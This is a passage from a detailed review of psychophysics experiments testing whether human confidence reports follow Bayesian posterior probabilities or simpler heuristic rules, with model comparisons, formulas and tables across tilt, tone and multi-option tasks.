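In Task B, tilt varies continuously and defines the categories, so we can reasonably assume that people base their decisions on tilt. The experimenter can then measure the boundary in degrees. Task B also gives people a reason to move the boundary as the noise changes. In Task A, the best boundary is at zero whatever the noise, so only the confidence ratings can show whether people take σ into account.

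### Rules without a posterior

The Bayesian observer in Task B switches from category 1 to category 2 where the log odds are zero. Solving for x gives

boundary² = [ (σ² + 9)(σ² + 144) / 135 ] × log[ (σ² + 144) / (σ² + 9) ]

The table compares this boundary with a straight line drawn through its values at σ = 0 and σ = 10.

| Noise σ | Bayesian boundary | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.2° | 5.2° |
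| 5° | 8.3° | 8.9° |
| 10° | 12.6° | 12.6° |

At σ = 5 the line is about 0.6 degrees too high, and the gap never exceeds 0.8 degrees for σ between 0 and 10. An observer using the line would need an estimate of σ, an intercept and a slope, but not a posterior or knowledge of how the categories are distributed.

The difference hardly affects accuracy. At σ = 5, the Bayesian boundary gives 68.4% correct answers and the line gives 68.3%, a difference of about one mistake per thousand trials. Ignoring the noise reduces accuracy much more. An observer who kept the boundary at 5.2 degrees when σ was 10 would be right 56.0% of the time instead of 59.6%.

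Adler and Ma based two models on this observation. In the linear rule, every boundary between neighbouring responses, including those between confidence levels, is at k + mσ. In the quadratic rule, it is at k + mσ². Each boundary has its own k and m, which they estimate from the person's responses. They chose these shapes because the Bayesian boundaries are close to linear in σ over some ranges and close to quadratic over others.

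In Task A, the Bayesian boundaries are exactly quadratic. Someone who changes their rating at log odds of L does so at x = L(σ² + 25)/8, which is the quadratic rule k + mσ² with k = 25m. The quadratic rule can therefore match the Bayesian observer perfectly, provided there is no noise in the decision itself. But it also allows other ratios of k to m, and the ratio can vary from one boundary to the next. If the quadratic rule predicts new trials better than the Bayesian model in Task A, the likely reason is that people's boundaries move with the noise but not in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires.

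The researchers tested three other main models. In the fixed model, the boundaries stay at the same tilt whatever the noise. In the orientation estimation model, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the tilt instead of the category, working out the most probable tilt given which tilts are common in the task. The observer then compares this estimate with fixed boundaries. In the linear neural model, the response depends on a weighted sum of the activity of hypothetical neurons that fire more when the stimulus is clearer.

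### How the models compared

Adler and Ma fitted each model to both tasks at once and scored it by leave-one-out cross-validation. The table shows differences in the score, summed over the 11 people, with intervals from repeatedly resampling the group.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model over fixed boundaries | 2265 | 498 to 4253 |
| Bayesian model with decision noise over the version without | 804 | 510 to 1134 |
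| Linear rule over Bayesian model with decision noise | 1398 | 571 to 2644 |
| Quadratic rule over Bayesian model with decision noise | 1167 | 858 to 2698 |

The fixed model fit much worse, which shows that people take their own uncertainty into account from trial to trial. Adding decision noise, which is random variation in the log odds themselves, improved the Bayesian model's fit, so the researchers kept it for all later comparisons. Even with this noise, the Bayesian model fit less well than both simple rules.

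By the convention the researchers cite, a difference of more than 5 is very strong evidence. But these differences are summed over 47,520 trials, so the evidence can be very strong even though the difference on each trial is small. The linear rule's lead of 1398 means that, on a typical trial, it assigned about 3% more probability to the person's response than the Bayesian model did. The Bayesian model's lead over fixed boundaries is about 5% per trial.

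The Bayesian model mispredicted responses mostly for the clearest stimuli and the steepest tilts. It had to use the same log-odds criteria at all six levels of reliability, so criteria that suited the unclear stimuli restricted its predictions for the clear ones. The linear and quadratic rules fit the responses well at most levels.

The orientation estimation model fit worse than the Bayesian one, by 2041 (385 to 3623). When a stimulus is very unclear, the most probable tilt is close to zero, so in Task B this model wrongly predicts confident reports of category 1. The linear neural model fit about as well as the Bayesian one overall (the interval on the difference included zero), but it missed the main patterns in the data. So using σ without computing a posterior over the categories does not guarantee a good fit.

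The Bayesian model in these comparisons was the most lenient of three versions. In the strictest, a given posterior always leads to the same rating, in both tasks and for both categories, as it should under the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. The second allows separate criteria for each task, and the most lenient also allows separate criteria for the two categories in Task B. Adler and Ma used the most lenient version as their main Bayesian model because it fitted much better than the other two.

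They justify the extra freedom by how the posteriors are distributed in Task B. The posterior for category 2 can come close to 1, but the posterior for category 1 can never exceed 0.80, even without noise. People might stretch the scale for category 1 so that they can still use the top rating. That would be natural, but their ratings would then no longer depend on the posterior alone. The strict form of the hypothesis therefore did poorly even before the comparison with the simple rules.

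A later experiment with Task B found that people's choices depended on uncertainty in the same way. Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025), in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, tested 78 people, 34 of them autistic, at seven levels of contrast. For each person at each contrast, they estimated the noise and boundary that best explained how often the person answered "narrow" or "broad" for each category. As contrast fell, the boundaries moved outwards by similar amounts in both groups.

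The boundaries were also further from the best position at low contrast. This finding is a little less secure, because the paper's printed formula for the best position is missing a square root over one factor. For an observer without noise, the printed version would give 16 degrees instead of 5.2. The finding that the boundaries moved outward does not depend on this formula.

### Giving the Bayesian observer wrong beliefs

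Adler and Ma also tested whether mistaken beliefs, about the task or about oneself, could rescue the Bayesian model.

They had assumed that noise follows a smooth curve as reliability changes. When they instead estimated the noise, σ, separately at each reliability level, the quadratic rule was ahead of the Bayesian model by 1676 (839 to 2730). They then allowed the Bayesian model to use incorrect values for the spread of tilts in each category. This improved its score by 908 (318 to 1661) but left it 768 behind the quadratic rule (399 to 1144).

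Allowing the Bayesian observer to be wrong about its own noise helped more. In this version, one value of σ sets how much the measurements actually vary, and the observer uses another in Bayes' rule. This improved the score by 1310 (580 to 2175) and left the quadratic rule ahead by 362 (162 to 602), less than 1% per trial.

It makes sense that this version came closest, because a Bayesian observer with a suitable false belief at each level of noise would make the same choices in Task B as the linear rule. For example, an observer whose noise is 5 degrees but who takes it to be 5.7 would put the Task B boundary at 8.9 degrees, where the straight line puts it. With such beliefs allowed, we can tell the two models apart only by the ratings and by whether the same beliefs also explain Task A. People do seem to misjudge their own noise in at least some settings. *Humans use underestimates of auditory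 spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports such an error for hearing.

The researchers also tested a mixture of Bayesian and heuristic confidence, similar to one Navajas and colleagues had proposed. Their model adds a bonus for precision (1/σ²) to the posterior probability of being correct. It beat the fixed model by 3059 (758 to 5528) but lost to the linear rule by 3478 (2211 to 5020).

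The simple rules have more freedom than the strict Bayesian models, but it is unlikely that they won by adapting to quirks in the data. Cross-validation penalises that kind of fit, and four other scores, including AIC, gave nearly the same ranking. In a recovery test with 352 simulated data sets, AIC selected the right model 87% of the time. The researchers also estimated each person's noise from their choices in Task A and used it unchanged to model Task B. The linear rule still beat the Bayesian model, by 1773 (451 to 2845), so its success did not depend on choosing convenient noise values for Task B.

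### Separate responses and a single task

In the main experiment, people reported their choice and their confidence with a single button press. Aitchison and colleagues had found that confidence looked more Bayesian when people reported the two separately, so Adler and Ma ran a second experiment. Eight new people chose a category with one hand and then rated their confidence with the other. To match Aitchison and colleagues' study, Adler and Ma also gave feedback on every test trial.

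The linear rule again beat the Bayesian model, by 396 (186 to 622), and the fixed model, by 2095 (1344 to 2889). Per trial, its lead over the Bayesian model was about half as large as in the main experiment. This could mean that separate responses or feedback make confidence somewhat more Bayesian, but the experiment changed both at once and the groups were small.

Doing two tasks in one session might also have confused people, so in a third experiment 15 new people did only Task B. The quadratic rule beat the Bayesian model by 1361 (777 to 2022) and the fixed model by 7326 (4905 to 9955).

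When the researchers fitted only the category choices from this third experiment, the linear rule and the Bayesian model did about equally well, with a difference of 117 (−76 to 436). The evidence against the Bayesian model in this experiment therefore came mainly from the ratings. In the main experiment, the linear rule fitted better even on the choices alone, by 595 (311 to 927).

### Real mechanism or benchmark

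Adler and Ma describe two ways to interpret the success of their simple rules. The rules might describe what people actually do, in which case they should work in many different tasks and there should be some reason why the brain would use them. Alternatively, they might only be a benchmark showing that a better fit is possible, and researchers would still need to find a principled model that fits equally well. Adler and Ma lean towards the benchmark interpretation, and conclude that "the purest form of the Bayesian confidence hypothesis" does not describe confidence reports particularly well.

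Their caution is justified, because the rules fit well once someone has chosen k and m for every boundary but do not explain how a person would arrive at those numbers. In the main experiment, people got feedback on individual answers only for stimuli clearer than any in the test, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error how far to move each boundary as the stimuli got less clear. A Bayesian observer could work this out from the categories and an estimate of σ. If the simple rules are the real mechanism, the slopes must come from somewhere else, such as long experience of seeing things unclearly.

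Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, offer a rule with a clearer rationale. They propose that people divide the distance between the measurement and the boundary by an estimate of their own noise:

confidence = |x − boundary| / estimated σ

If someone gives a high rating whenever this ratio exceeds a fixed value, the distance needed for that rating grows in proportion to σ. For Task A, this is the linear rule with k set to zero, so the person does not have to learn a separate slope for each level of noise.

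The ratio measures how likely the person is to make the same choice again, which can differ from the probability that the choice is correct. Suppose someone sees a tilt of 1 degree in Task A perfectly clearly. They would choose category 2 every time, so the ratio would be extremely high, but they would be right only 58% of the time.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues refitted data from 19 people in Adler and Ma's experiments. Dividing distance by the noise fit better than distance alone for all 19, with a median difference in AIC of 1,179.5. Letting the estimate of the noise vary randomly from trial to trial improved the fit again for all 19, by a median of 285.2. These comparisons confirm that people use an estimate of the noise, but they do not show that the ratio fits better than the posterior, because the ratio rule was compared only with simpler versions of itself.

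The rule may also depend on Bayesian inference at an earlier step. The researchers calculated that if people estimate their noise, σ, by Bayes' rule, their estimates should vary more when a task has more levels of uncertainty. In six experiments with 160 people in total, the estimates did appear to vary more with more levels. A person could therefore estimate σ by Bayes' rule and then use it in a rule that computes no posterior over the categories.

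The ratio also has uses outside perception, which counts in its favour as a possible mechanism. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* applies it to choices between a lottery and a safe option, where the evidence is the difference in how much the person choosing values each option.

Adler and Ma also consider whether to call people's behaviour "approximately Bayesian" or "non-Bayesian". They regard this as a semantic question when the answer depends on what someone means by "approximate". It becomes a question about the brain if we ask why the behaviour deviates from Bayesian inference. For example, the brain might be doing as well as it can given limits on the energy neurons use to fire and on the wiring between them. If a principle of this kind predicted the particular deviations in the data, that would be a reason to describe the behaviour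 as constrained Bayesian inference.

### The same tasks with sounds

West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, tested whether the simple rules also work for hearing. They tested 12 people and analysed eight, after excluding one who performed at chance and three for other problems, such as giving the top rating on every trial of a session. Each person did both of Adler and Ma's tasks with striped patches and again with tones, which they sorted into categories by pitch. In the tone version of Task A, the categories had means of 2,300 and 3,100 hertz. In the tone version of Task B, both had a mean of 2,700 hertz, with spreads of 125 and 500 hertz. To vary the uncertainty, the researchers used four levels of contrast for the patches and four levels of loudness for the tones.

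They compared fixed boundaries, several Bayesian models and a group of rules in which the boundaries move with σ. This group included the linear and quadratic rules and one with boundaries at k + mσᵃ, where the exponent a is also free. The table gives the AIC (lower is better) of the best model of each type, summed over the eight people.

| Task | Fixed boundaries | Boundaries that move with σ | Bayesian |
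|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, patches | 16,667 | 13,803 | 14,421 |
| Task A, tones | 18,910 | 13,021 | 14,207 |
| Task B, patches | 17,146 | 14,541 | 16,839 |
| Task B, tones | 18,398 | 13,190 | 17,746 |

A rule with moving boundaries fit best in all four cases and for every person. The Bayesian models came fairly close in Task A but did far worse in Task B, and with tones they were only slightly better than fixed boundaries. Allowing for decision noise or wrong beliefs about the categories did not change the outcome.

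But no single rule was best throughout. In Task B with patches, the quadratic rule was best for four people, the linear rule for two and the free exponent for two. With tones, the free exponent was best for five and the linear rule for three. The rule with the free exponent also needed different parameter values for sight and hearing. West and colleagues suggest that people use the same general method but tune it to the sense and the task. The tones, at least, were a weak test of the rule's exact shape, because people responded almost alike to the two quietest levels and almost alike to the two loudest. This left in effect only two levels of noise, and both a straight line and a curve can pass through any two points.

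The Bayesian models' failure in Task B is much larger here than in Adler and Ma's data. Per trial, the winning rule's advantage was about 4% in Adler and Ma's main experiment, but roughly 20% with West and colleagues' patches and almost 50% with their tones. This may be partly because the models don't account for stimuli that people missed altogether. They assume that every stimulus produces a measurement, however noisy, and don't allow for lapses. At the lowest intensities, people divided their answers about evenly between the categories and reported less confidence than the Bayesian models predicted.

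The quietest tones were close to the threshold of hearing. A Bayesian observer who did not hear a tone would have no evidence for either category and would give each a probability of 0.5. The observer would therefore guess and report low confidence, as people did. Boundaries that move freely with σ can imitate this guessing, so some of their advantage may come from compensating for a poor model of the measurement.

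## Two-choice tasks: does confidence adjust when difficulty is known?

Model fitting favoured the Bayesian account in the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, where a Bayesian model fitted people's confidence ratings better than two heuristics did. Xue and colleagues, who argue against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, cite the Aitchison paper as the only one to have found support for it in a simple two-choice task.

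### Which display held the target?

Twenty-six students at Oxford watched pairs of displays. Each display showed a ring of six striped patches for about 83 milliseconds, with a one-second gap between the two. The patches had a contrast of 0.10, except for a target patch in one of the displays, whose contrast was higher by one of four amounts from 0.015 to 0.15. People reported which display contained the target and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. After each of the 480 trials, they learned whether they had been right. Eleven people chose first and then rated their confidence. The other fifteen did both at once by sliding a marker left or right of centre, further out if they were more confident.

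Each display gives the observer its own noisy signal, so the evidence on a trial consists of two numbers. Aitchison and colleagues compared three ways of turning them into confidence. The Difference model subtracts the signal of the rejected display from that of the chosen one. The Max model uses only the signal of the chosen display. The Bayesian model computes the probability that the choice is correct. The observer does not know which of the four contrasts appeared, so Bayes' rule has to allow for all of them:

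log odds = log Σ exp[ (2s·x_chosen − s²)/σ² ] − log Σ exp[ (2s·x_other − s²)/σ² ]

Each sum runs over the four values of s, the target's extra contrast, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two signals.

If every target had the same contrast, the formula would simplify to 2s(x_chosen − x_other)/σ². Confidence would then depend only on the difference between the signals (a standard result that *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* also uses), so nobody could tell the Bayesian model from the Difference model. The models differ when contrasts are mixed, because strong signals suggest a high-contrast target, and the higher the contrast, the more each unit of difference adds to the log odds. The table shows three pairs of signals for σ = 0.07, a value that Aitchison and colleagues use in their illustrations.

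| Chosen signal | Other signal | Difference model | Max model | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

The Difference model gives the same confidence for the last two pairs, and the Max model gives the same confidence for the first two. The Bayesian observer is about equally confident in the first and third pairs and clearly less confident in the second.

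Among the people who chose first and rated afterwards, the data favoured the Bayesian model by a factor of about 10²⁵. Among those who did both at once, the factor was about 10⁴. These factors build up over thousands of trials. Per trial, the Bayesian model gave people's responses about 1% more probability in the first group and about 0.1% more in the second. Both calculations assume that everyone in a group used the same model. When Aitchison and colleagues allowed people to differ, the Bayesian model still fitted clearly better in the first group. In the second, about half the people fitted the Bayesian model better and half the Max model. The Difference model, which researchers commonly use, fitted worst in both groups.

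Aitchison and colleagues suggest that choosing and rating at the same time may be so demanding that people simplify the confidence computation. Alternatively, a single response may lead people to judge how strong the stimulus looked, while a separate rating makes them judge a decision they have already made. They also mention that the earlier experiment by Barthelmé and Mamassian, in which people chose which of two stimuli to judge, favoured a rule similar to Max over the Bayesian one.

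Adler and Ma object that the stimuli covered only a small region of the possible pairs of signals, where the models' predictions may not differ much. Each trial had a target in one display and no extra contrast in the other. The models disagree most when both signals are strong, and in this design only noise could make both strong. In Aitchison and colleagues' own simulations, the models' predictions are similar, and they differ most clearly for errors at the second-highest contrast. An error there requires the wrong display's signal to exceed that of a strong target, so it must be strong too. The Max model therefore predicts fewer errors with the lowest rating than with ratings of 2 to 4. Adding extra contrast to both displays, but more to one, would have produced many more trials on which the models disagree.

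The experiment also varied only the strength of the target, not how noisy the signals were, so people never had to account for a change in σ. Aitchison and colleagues compared only three models and acknowledge that they could not test every heuristic. For example, an observer could subtract only part of the other signal. The predictions of that rule would fall between those of the Difference and Max models, as the Bayesian model's do. Their data are good evidence against the two rules they tested, at least when people respond twice, but weaker evidence that people compute a probability. When Adler and Ma used separate responses and feedback in their task, the linear rule still did best.

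### Criteria at constant odds

A Bayesian observer can set its confidence criteria anywhere, but a given rating should always stand for the same probability of being correct. Experimenters can therefore predict how the criteria should move when the task gets harder, and Xue and colleagues based their test on this prediction.

They keep the noise at 1 and centre the evidence distributions for "left" and "right" on −d′/2 and +d′/2, so the sensitivity, d′, is the distance between them. With equal priors,

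log odds = d′ × x

where x is the evidence on that trial. Suppose an observer reports high confidence when the odds of being correct exceed 2.7 to 1, which is a log odds of 1. The criterion on the evidence must then be at 1/d′. An observer who follows the raw-evidence hypothesis leaves the criterion where it is. The table compares the two for three levels of sensitivity. The last two columns give the percentage of "right" stimuli that each observer calls "right" with high confidence.

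| Sensitivity d′ | Bayesian criterion | Odds at a criterion of 1 | High confidence, Bayesian | High confidence, fixed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 4% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 69% | 50% |

The Bayesian observer's ratings change much more with difficulty, provided that the observer knows how hard each trial is.

To find a person's criteria, the researchers count responses beyond each cut-off. Let H be the proportion of "right" stimuli that get a response beyond the cut-off, and F the proportion of "left" stimuli that do. Then

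criterion = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the observer with the fixed criterion, H is 22.7% in the hardest condition and F is 10.6%. These correspond to −0.75 and −1.25, which gives a criterion of 1. Multiplying it by d′ gives the log odds, here 0.5.

Xue and colleagues then measured how much each criterion differed between the hardest and easiest conditions. Their change score is the difference between the two values divided by their sum, ignoring the sign. For the Bayesian observer in the table, the score is 0.6 for the criterion on the evidence and 0 for the log odds. For the observer with the fixed criterion, the scores are 0 and 0.6.

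### Three ways of presenting difficulty

The analysis of each of the three experiments included 20 people. They saw a striped patch embedded in visual noise for a tenth of a second, tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. They reported the direction and their confidence with one click. The patch's contrast was 4.5%, 6% or 8%.

People gave their confidence as a percentage from 50 to 100, which the researchers divided into six levels. A points system penalised overstating or understating confidence, and in the first and third experiments people could earn a bonus through it. Adler and Ma had avoided any such incentive. If the points system trained people to report probabilities, it should have favoured the Bayesian account.

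The experiments differed in how much people knew about the difficulty. In the first, which Shekhar and Rahnev had already published, the contrasts appeared in mixed order and people weren't told how hard each trial was, though they could see the contrast change. In the second, a cue before every patch indicated whether the trial would be easy, medium or difficult. People also got feedback on their accuracy at each level during 150 practice trials. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials in a row, and people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

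Xue and colleagues also fitted eight pairs of models to each experiment. In each pair, one model set its criteria on the raw evidence and the other on the posterior. The pairs differed in whether they allowed for lapses, noise in the confidence ratings, and different criteria for "left" and "right". The table gives the change scores for the people and for the best model of each kind, and the raw-evidence models' average lead in AIC.

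| | Difficulty not cued | Difficulty cued | Same difficulty for 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in criteria: people | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Raw-evidence model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian model | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Change in log odds: people | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Raw-evidence model | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Bayesian model | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Raw-evidence lead in AIC | 2,122 | 591 | 361 |

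In all three experiments, for each of the ten criteria, the log odds changed more than the criterion did. The raw-evidence model also beat the Bayesian one in all eight pairs in each experiment. In the first experiment, the worst raw-evidence model did better than the best Bayesian one, and the best raw-evidence model beat the best Bayesian one for all 20 people.

The raw-evidence models' lead in AIC fell mostly because people did fewer trials, with 2,800 each in the first experiment but 750 and 720 in the other two. Per trial, these models gave people's responses about 1.9% more probability in the first experiment, 2.0% in the second and 1.3% in the third. So the cue did not clearly make people more Bayesian. The lead per trial shrank only in the third experiment, where the difficulty stayed the same for many trials and people got constant feedback.

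People's criteria moved in the Bayesian direction, but not far enough to keep the odds constant. In the first experiment, the criteria were about 17% closer to zero in the easiest condition than in the hardest, whereas constant odds required them to be about 68% closer. In the third experiment, the corresponding figures were about 32% and 78%. These figures are rough because I worked them back from average change scores, which need not describe any one person.

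Some of this movement can occur without any change in the criteria. Lapses and noise in the ratings add randomness, which pulls the measured criteria towards zero, especially in easy conditions. That is why the raw-evidence models also show some change. This effect accounts for most of the movement in the first experiment but only about a third to a half in the other two. Some of the rest could be estimation error, since noisy estimates raise a score that ignores the sign. But people may also have adjusted their criteria a little when they knew the difficulty.

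The Bayesian models fit the movement of the criteria quite well in the second and third experiments, but they are far off on the log odds. The log odds are the criterion multiplied by the sensitivity, so the models must be wrong about the sensitivity. They seem to have understated how much better people did in the easy condition than in the hard one, because a smaller gap in sensitivity meant that the criteria had less far to move.

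Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in response times. They divided the responses into four equal groups by speed and treated the fastest as the most confident. The speed cut-offs stayed much more stable on the evidence scale (change scores of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.23) than in log odds (0.55, 0.51 and 0.63). So the result doesn't depend entirely on how people use a rating scale, although speed is only a rough stand-in for confidence.

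### What changes with practice

People moved towards the Bayesian pattern during the third experiment. Within a run of 120 trials, the raw-evidence models' average lead in AIC fell from 179 in the first half to 90 in the second, with a drop for all eight pairs. Over the whole experiment, the change score for the criteria rose from 0.24 in the first three runs to 0.47 in the last three, while the score for the log odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52. The two scores were almost equal by the end, so people were about midway between the two accounts on this measure.

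Xue and colleagues had planned the comparison within runs, but the comparison between the first and last runs was exploratory and used half the data at a time. The criteria scores in both halves are higher than the score of 0.19 for the whole experiment, probably because estimates from fewer trials are noisier. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

The drift has at least two explanations. People may have been learning how sensitive they were at each level and using this to compute better probabilities. Or, since they got feedback after every trial, they may have noticed that impressions of a certain strength were usually right in the easy runs and often wrong in the hard ones, and changed their ratings to match. Someone could do this without a likelihood or a prior. Introducing a new level of difficulty after the feedback had stopped would help distinguish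 the two explanations. Someone who computes probabilities could place the criteria correctly once they knew their new sensitivity, while someone who had learned from feedback could only generalize from similar cases.

### Could a Bayesian observer produce these ratings?

Xue and colleagues consider whether people might estimate the probability of being correct after all, but hold wrong beliefs about the task or make errors in the computation.

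People might misjudge the difficulty. Suppose that an observer's sensitivity is 0.5 in the hard condition and 2 in the easy one, but the observer believes the values are 0.8 and 1.25. An observer who applied Bayes' rule with these beliefs would put the criterion for odds of 2.7 at 1.25 in the hard condition and 0.8 in the easy one. The change score for the criterion would be 0.22. The researchers calculate log odds by multiplying the criterion by the true sensitivity, so they would find a change score of 0.44 for the log odds. Both scores are close to what they measured in the second experiment (0.17 and 0.46), so a Bayesian observer who underestimates the difference in difficulty could produce much the same pattern.

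But such an observer would have to be very badly informed. The true sensitivities correspond to being right 60% and 84% of the time, and the believed ones to 66% and 73%. People in the second and third experiments had practised with feedback at each difficulty level, and a cue or an announcement told them which level they were facing. Xue and colleagues therefore think it extremely unlikely that people failed to notice how much their performance varied. People could, however, know how often they are right at each level without using that knowledge when they rate their confidence on a particular trial. The researchers could have tested whether people held the wrong beliefs by asking them to estimate their accuracy at each level and checking whether the estimates were close to the truth or too close together.

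People might also compute the probability correctly but be reluctant to report it. For example, a Bayesian observer gives many high ratings in an easy run, but people who want to use the whole scale within each run might hold some of them back. Xue and colleagues point out that this reluctance would need to be just the right size to keep the criteria nearly constant. They also find it unlikely that people ignored such a prominent cue.

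Xue and colleagues suspect instead that people do not estimate the probability of being correct, although their data cannot settle this. The raw-evidence models fit the data without extra mechanisms, and a modified Bayesian model would have to behave much like a raw-evidence model to fit as well. They do not think the result refutes the wider Bayesian framework, which they regard as a way of thinking that no single experiment could falsify.

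In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev propose testing a different claim, that the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule. An algorithm can do this even with wrong priors or wrong beliefs about the task. The observer who takes sensitivities of 0.5 and 2 to be 0.8 and 1.25 therefore violates the Bayesian confidence hypothesis but satisfies the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. If this observer and a raw-evidence observer give the same responses, the data don't favor either one.

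Xue and Rahnev recommend separating such models with simple tasks that have many conditions. Their example is a tilt task with four priors, four reward structures and four contrasts, which makes 64 combinations. The experiments on cued difficulty had three contrasts, equal priors and a single reward structure. When there are only a few conditions, a researcher can fit each one by assuming that participants hold particular wrong beliefs. In the 64-condition task, the same beliefs about the four contrasts would have to explain the ratings under every prior and reward structure.

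### Units of noise and degrees of tilt

The success of nearly fixed criteria seems to contradict the results for tilted gratings, where fixed boundaries fitted very badly. The unusual Task B, with its narrow and broad categories, does not fully explain the contradiction. When Adler and Ma fitted Task A alone, which is closer to an ordinary left-or-right judgement, the quadratic rule still beat the fixed model by 3534 (2529 to 4552).

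However, "fixed" refers to different scales in the two studies. Adler and Ma measure boundaries in degrees of tilt. Xue and colleagues measure criteria in units of noise, so a criterion of 1 is one standard deviation from the neutral point. If the noise is larger when the contrast is low, a criterion that stays at 1 corresponds to a boundary in degrees that moves outwards in proportion to σ.

In the example with two fixed stimuli at −1 and +1, noise levels (σ) of 1, 2 and 4 give sensitivities of 2, 1 and 0.5, the same values as before. The table compares three observers who all put the boundary for high confidence at 2 when σ is 2.

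| Noise σ | Sensitivity d′ | Fixed on the stimulus scale | Fixed in units of noise | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Xue and colleagues would measure each observer's criterion as the boundary divided by σ. From the hardest condition to the easiest, this criterion would rise from 0.5 to 2 for the observer with a boundary fixed on the stimulus scale, stay at 1 for the observer with a boundary fixed in units of noise, and fall from 2 to 0.5 for the Bayesian. People's criteria fell slightly. If contrast works by changing the noise, their boundaries must have grown a little faster than σ, but much more slowly than σ², which is the rate Bayes' rule requires in this task.

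The two studies are then compatible, because in both, people move their boundaries with the noise, but not as Bayes' rule requires. A criterion fixed in units of noise also gives the same ratings as the ratio rule of Boundy-Singer and colleagues, if the observer knows σ.

This reconciliation is an inference, and it depends on how the evidence is scaled. If higher contrast strengthens the signal without changing the noise, one unit of noise is the same amount of evidence in every condition. People's criteria are then nearly fixed in the ordinary sense, and people don't need to know σ. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people divide the evidence by the noise, because their model keeps the noise constant.

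For their patches, a change in the signal is quite plausible. The two tilts were 90 degrees apart, so people probably made mistakes because the pattern was hard to see in the visual noise, not because they misjudged its angle by many degrees. Lee and colleagues point out that observers in such tasks may not be using tilt. An observer could instead judge how much the image resembles one pattern rather than the other. The midpoint of that scale is an image with both patterns superimposed, not a single pattern halfway between the two angles, so a boundary on the scale has no value in degrees.

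The same ambiguity affected earlier work on attention by Rahnev and colleagues. People reported seeing a faint pattern more readily in places they were not attending to, even when they could detect it equally well with or without attention. Rahnev and colleagues explained this by saying that people used the same criterion in both cases, and the noisier, unattended signals crossed it more often. Lee and colleagues show that if the noise doubles without attention, any criterion less than twice as high would produce the same result, including one that stayed fixed or rose by half.

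Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers control how much the stimuli vary. Lee and colleagues describe two, one by Zak and colleagues and one by Rahnev, in which the stimuli varied so much that the observer's own noise hardly mattered. People generally moved their decision criteria when the uncertainty changed, but kept the criteria for different conditions closer together than they should have. In Zak and colleagues' experiment, people who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best criteria.

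## Three or more options: does the runner-up matter?

Even if the brain computes a posterior probability for every option, it still needs a rule, or readout, for turning those posteriors into a single confidence value. The readout could be p, the posterior of the chosen option, as the Bayesian confidence hypothesis holds, or that option's lead over the runner-up, or the entropy of all the posteriors. The tasks so far can't distinguish these readouts because they gave people only two options, which makes all three functionally equivalent (the lead, for example, is 2p − 1, which always rises with p).

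A third option makes it possible to tell them apart. The table gives the values for three sets of posteriors, with entropy in bits. Entropy for three options is highest, at 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely.

| Posteriors | Chosen option | Lead over runner-up | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 1.54 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

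An observer who reports the probability of being correct is more confident in the first case than in the second. So is one who uses entropy, because the first case almost rules out one option. An observer who uses the lead over the runner-up is more confident in the second case, where that lead is larger. The third case has the same top posterior as the first but higher entropy, so only the observer who uses entropy is less confident in it than in the first.

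### A black dot and three coloured groups

*Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020) compared these readouts in three experiments with 13, 11 and 11 people. Each display had three clusters of 375 dots, each in its own colour, and one black dot. The researchers asked people to imagine looking down on three groups in coloured shirts. The black dot was a member of one of the groups, but people could not see that member's shirt colour. They chose a group and rated their confidence on a four-step scale. The display stayed on the screen until they had finished, so they could see how each group was distributed and locate the black dot with little trouble.

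In all three main models, the observer computes a posterior for each group and chooses the group with the highest. The Max model bases confidence on that highest posterior, the Difference model on how far it exceeds the second-highest, and the Entropy model on the entropy of the posterior distribution over all three groups. The models have the same free parameters, including one for random error in the posteriors, so any difference in AIC comes only from how they compute confidence.

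In one layout from the first experiment, the Max and Difference models predict low confidence in different places. The groups were centred at −3, −2 and 3 degrees along a horizontal line, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Ignoring noise, a black dot at −2.5, midway between the two close groups, has posteriors of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01. At 0.5, midway between the second group and the isolated one, they are 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40. The highest posterior is lower at 0.5, so the Max observer should be least confident around there. The Difference observer uses the lead of the highest posterior over the second highest, which is zero at both points but grows more slowly around −2.5. One degree to the right of −2.5 the lead is 0.12, compared with 0.51 one degree to the right of 0.5. The Difference observer should therefore have low confidence across a broad region around the close pair. People's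 average confidence was lowest in that region, and only the Difference model reproduced this.

The table gives the Difference model's lead in AIC, summed over people, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Over the Max model | Over the Entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: groups in a row | 391 (222 to 569) | 1,937 (1,363 to 2,562) |
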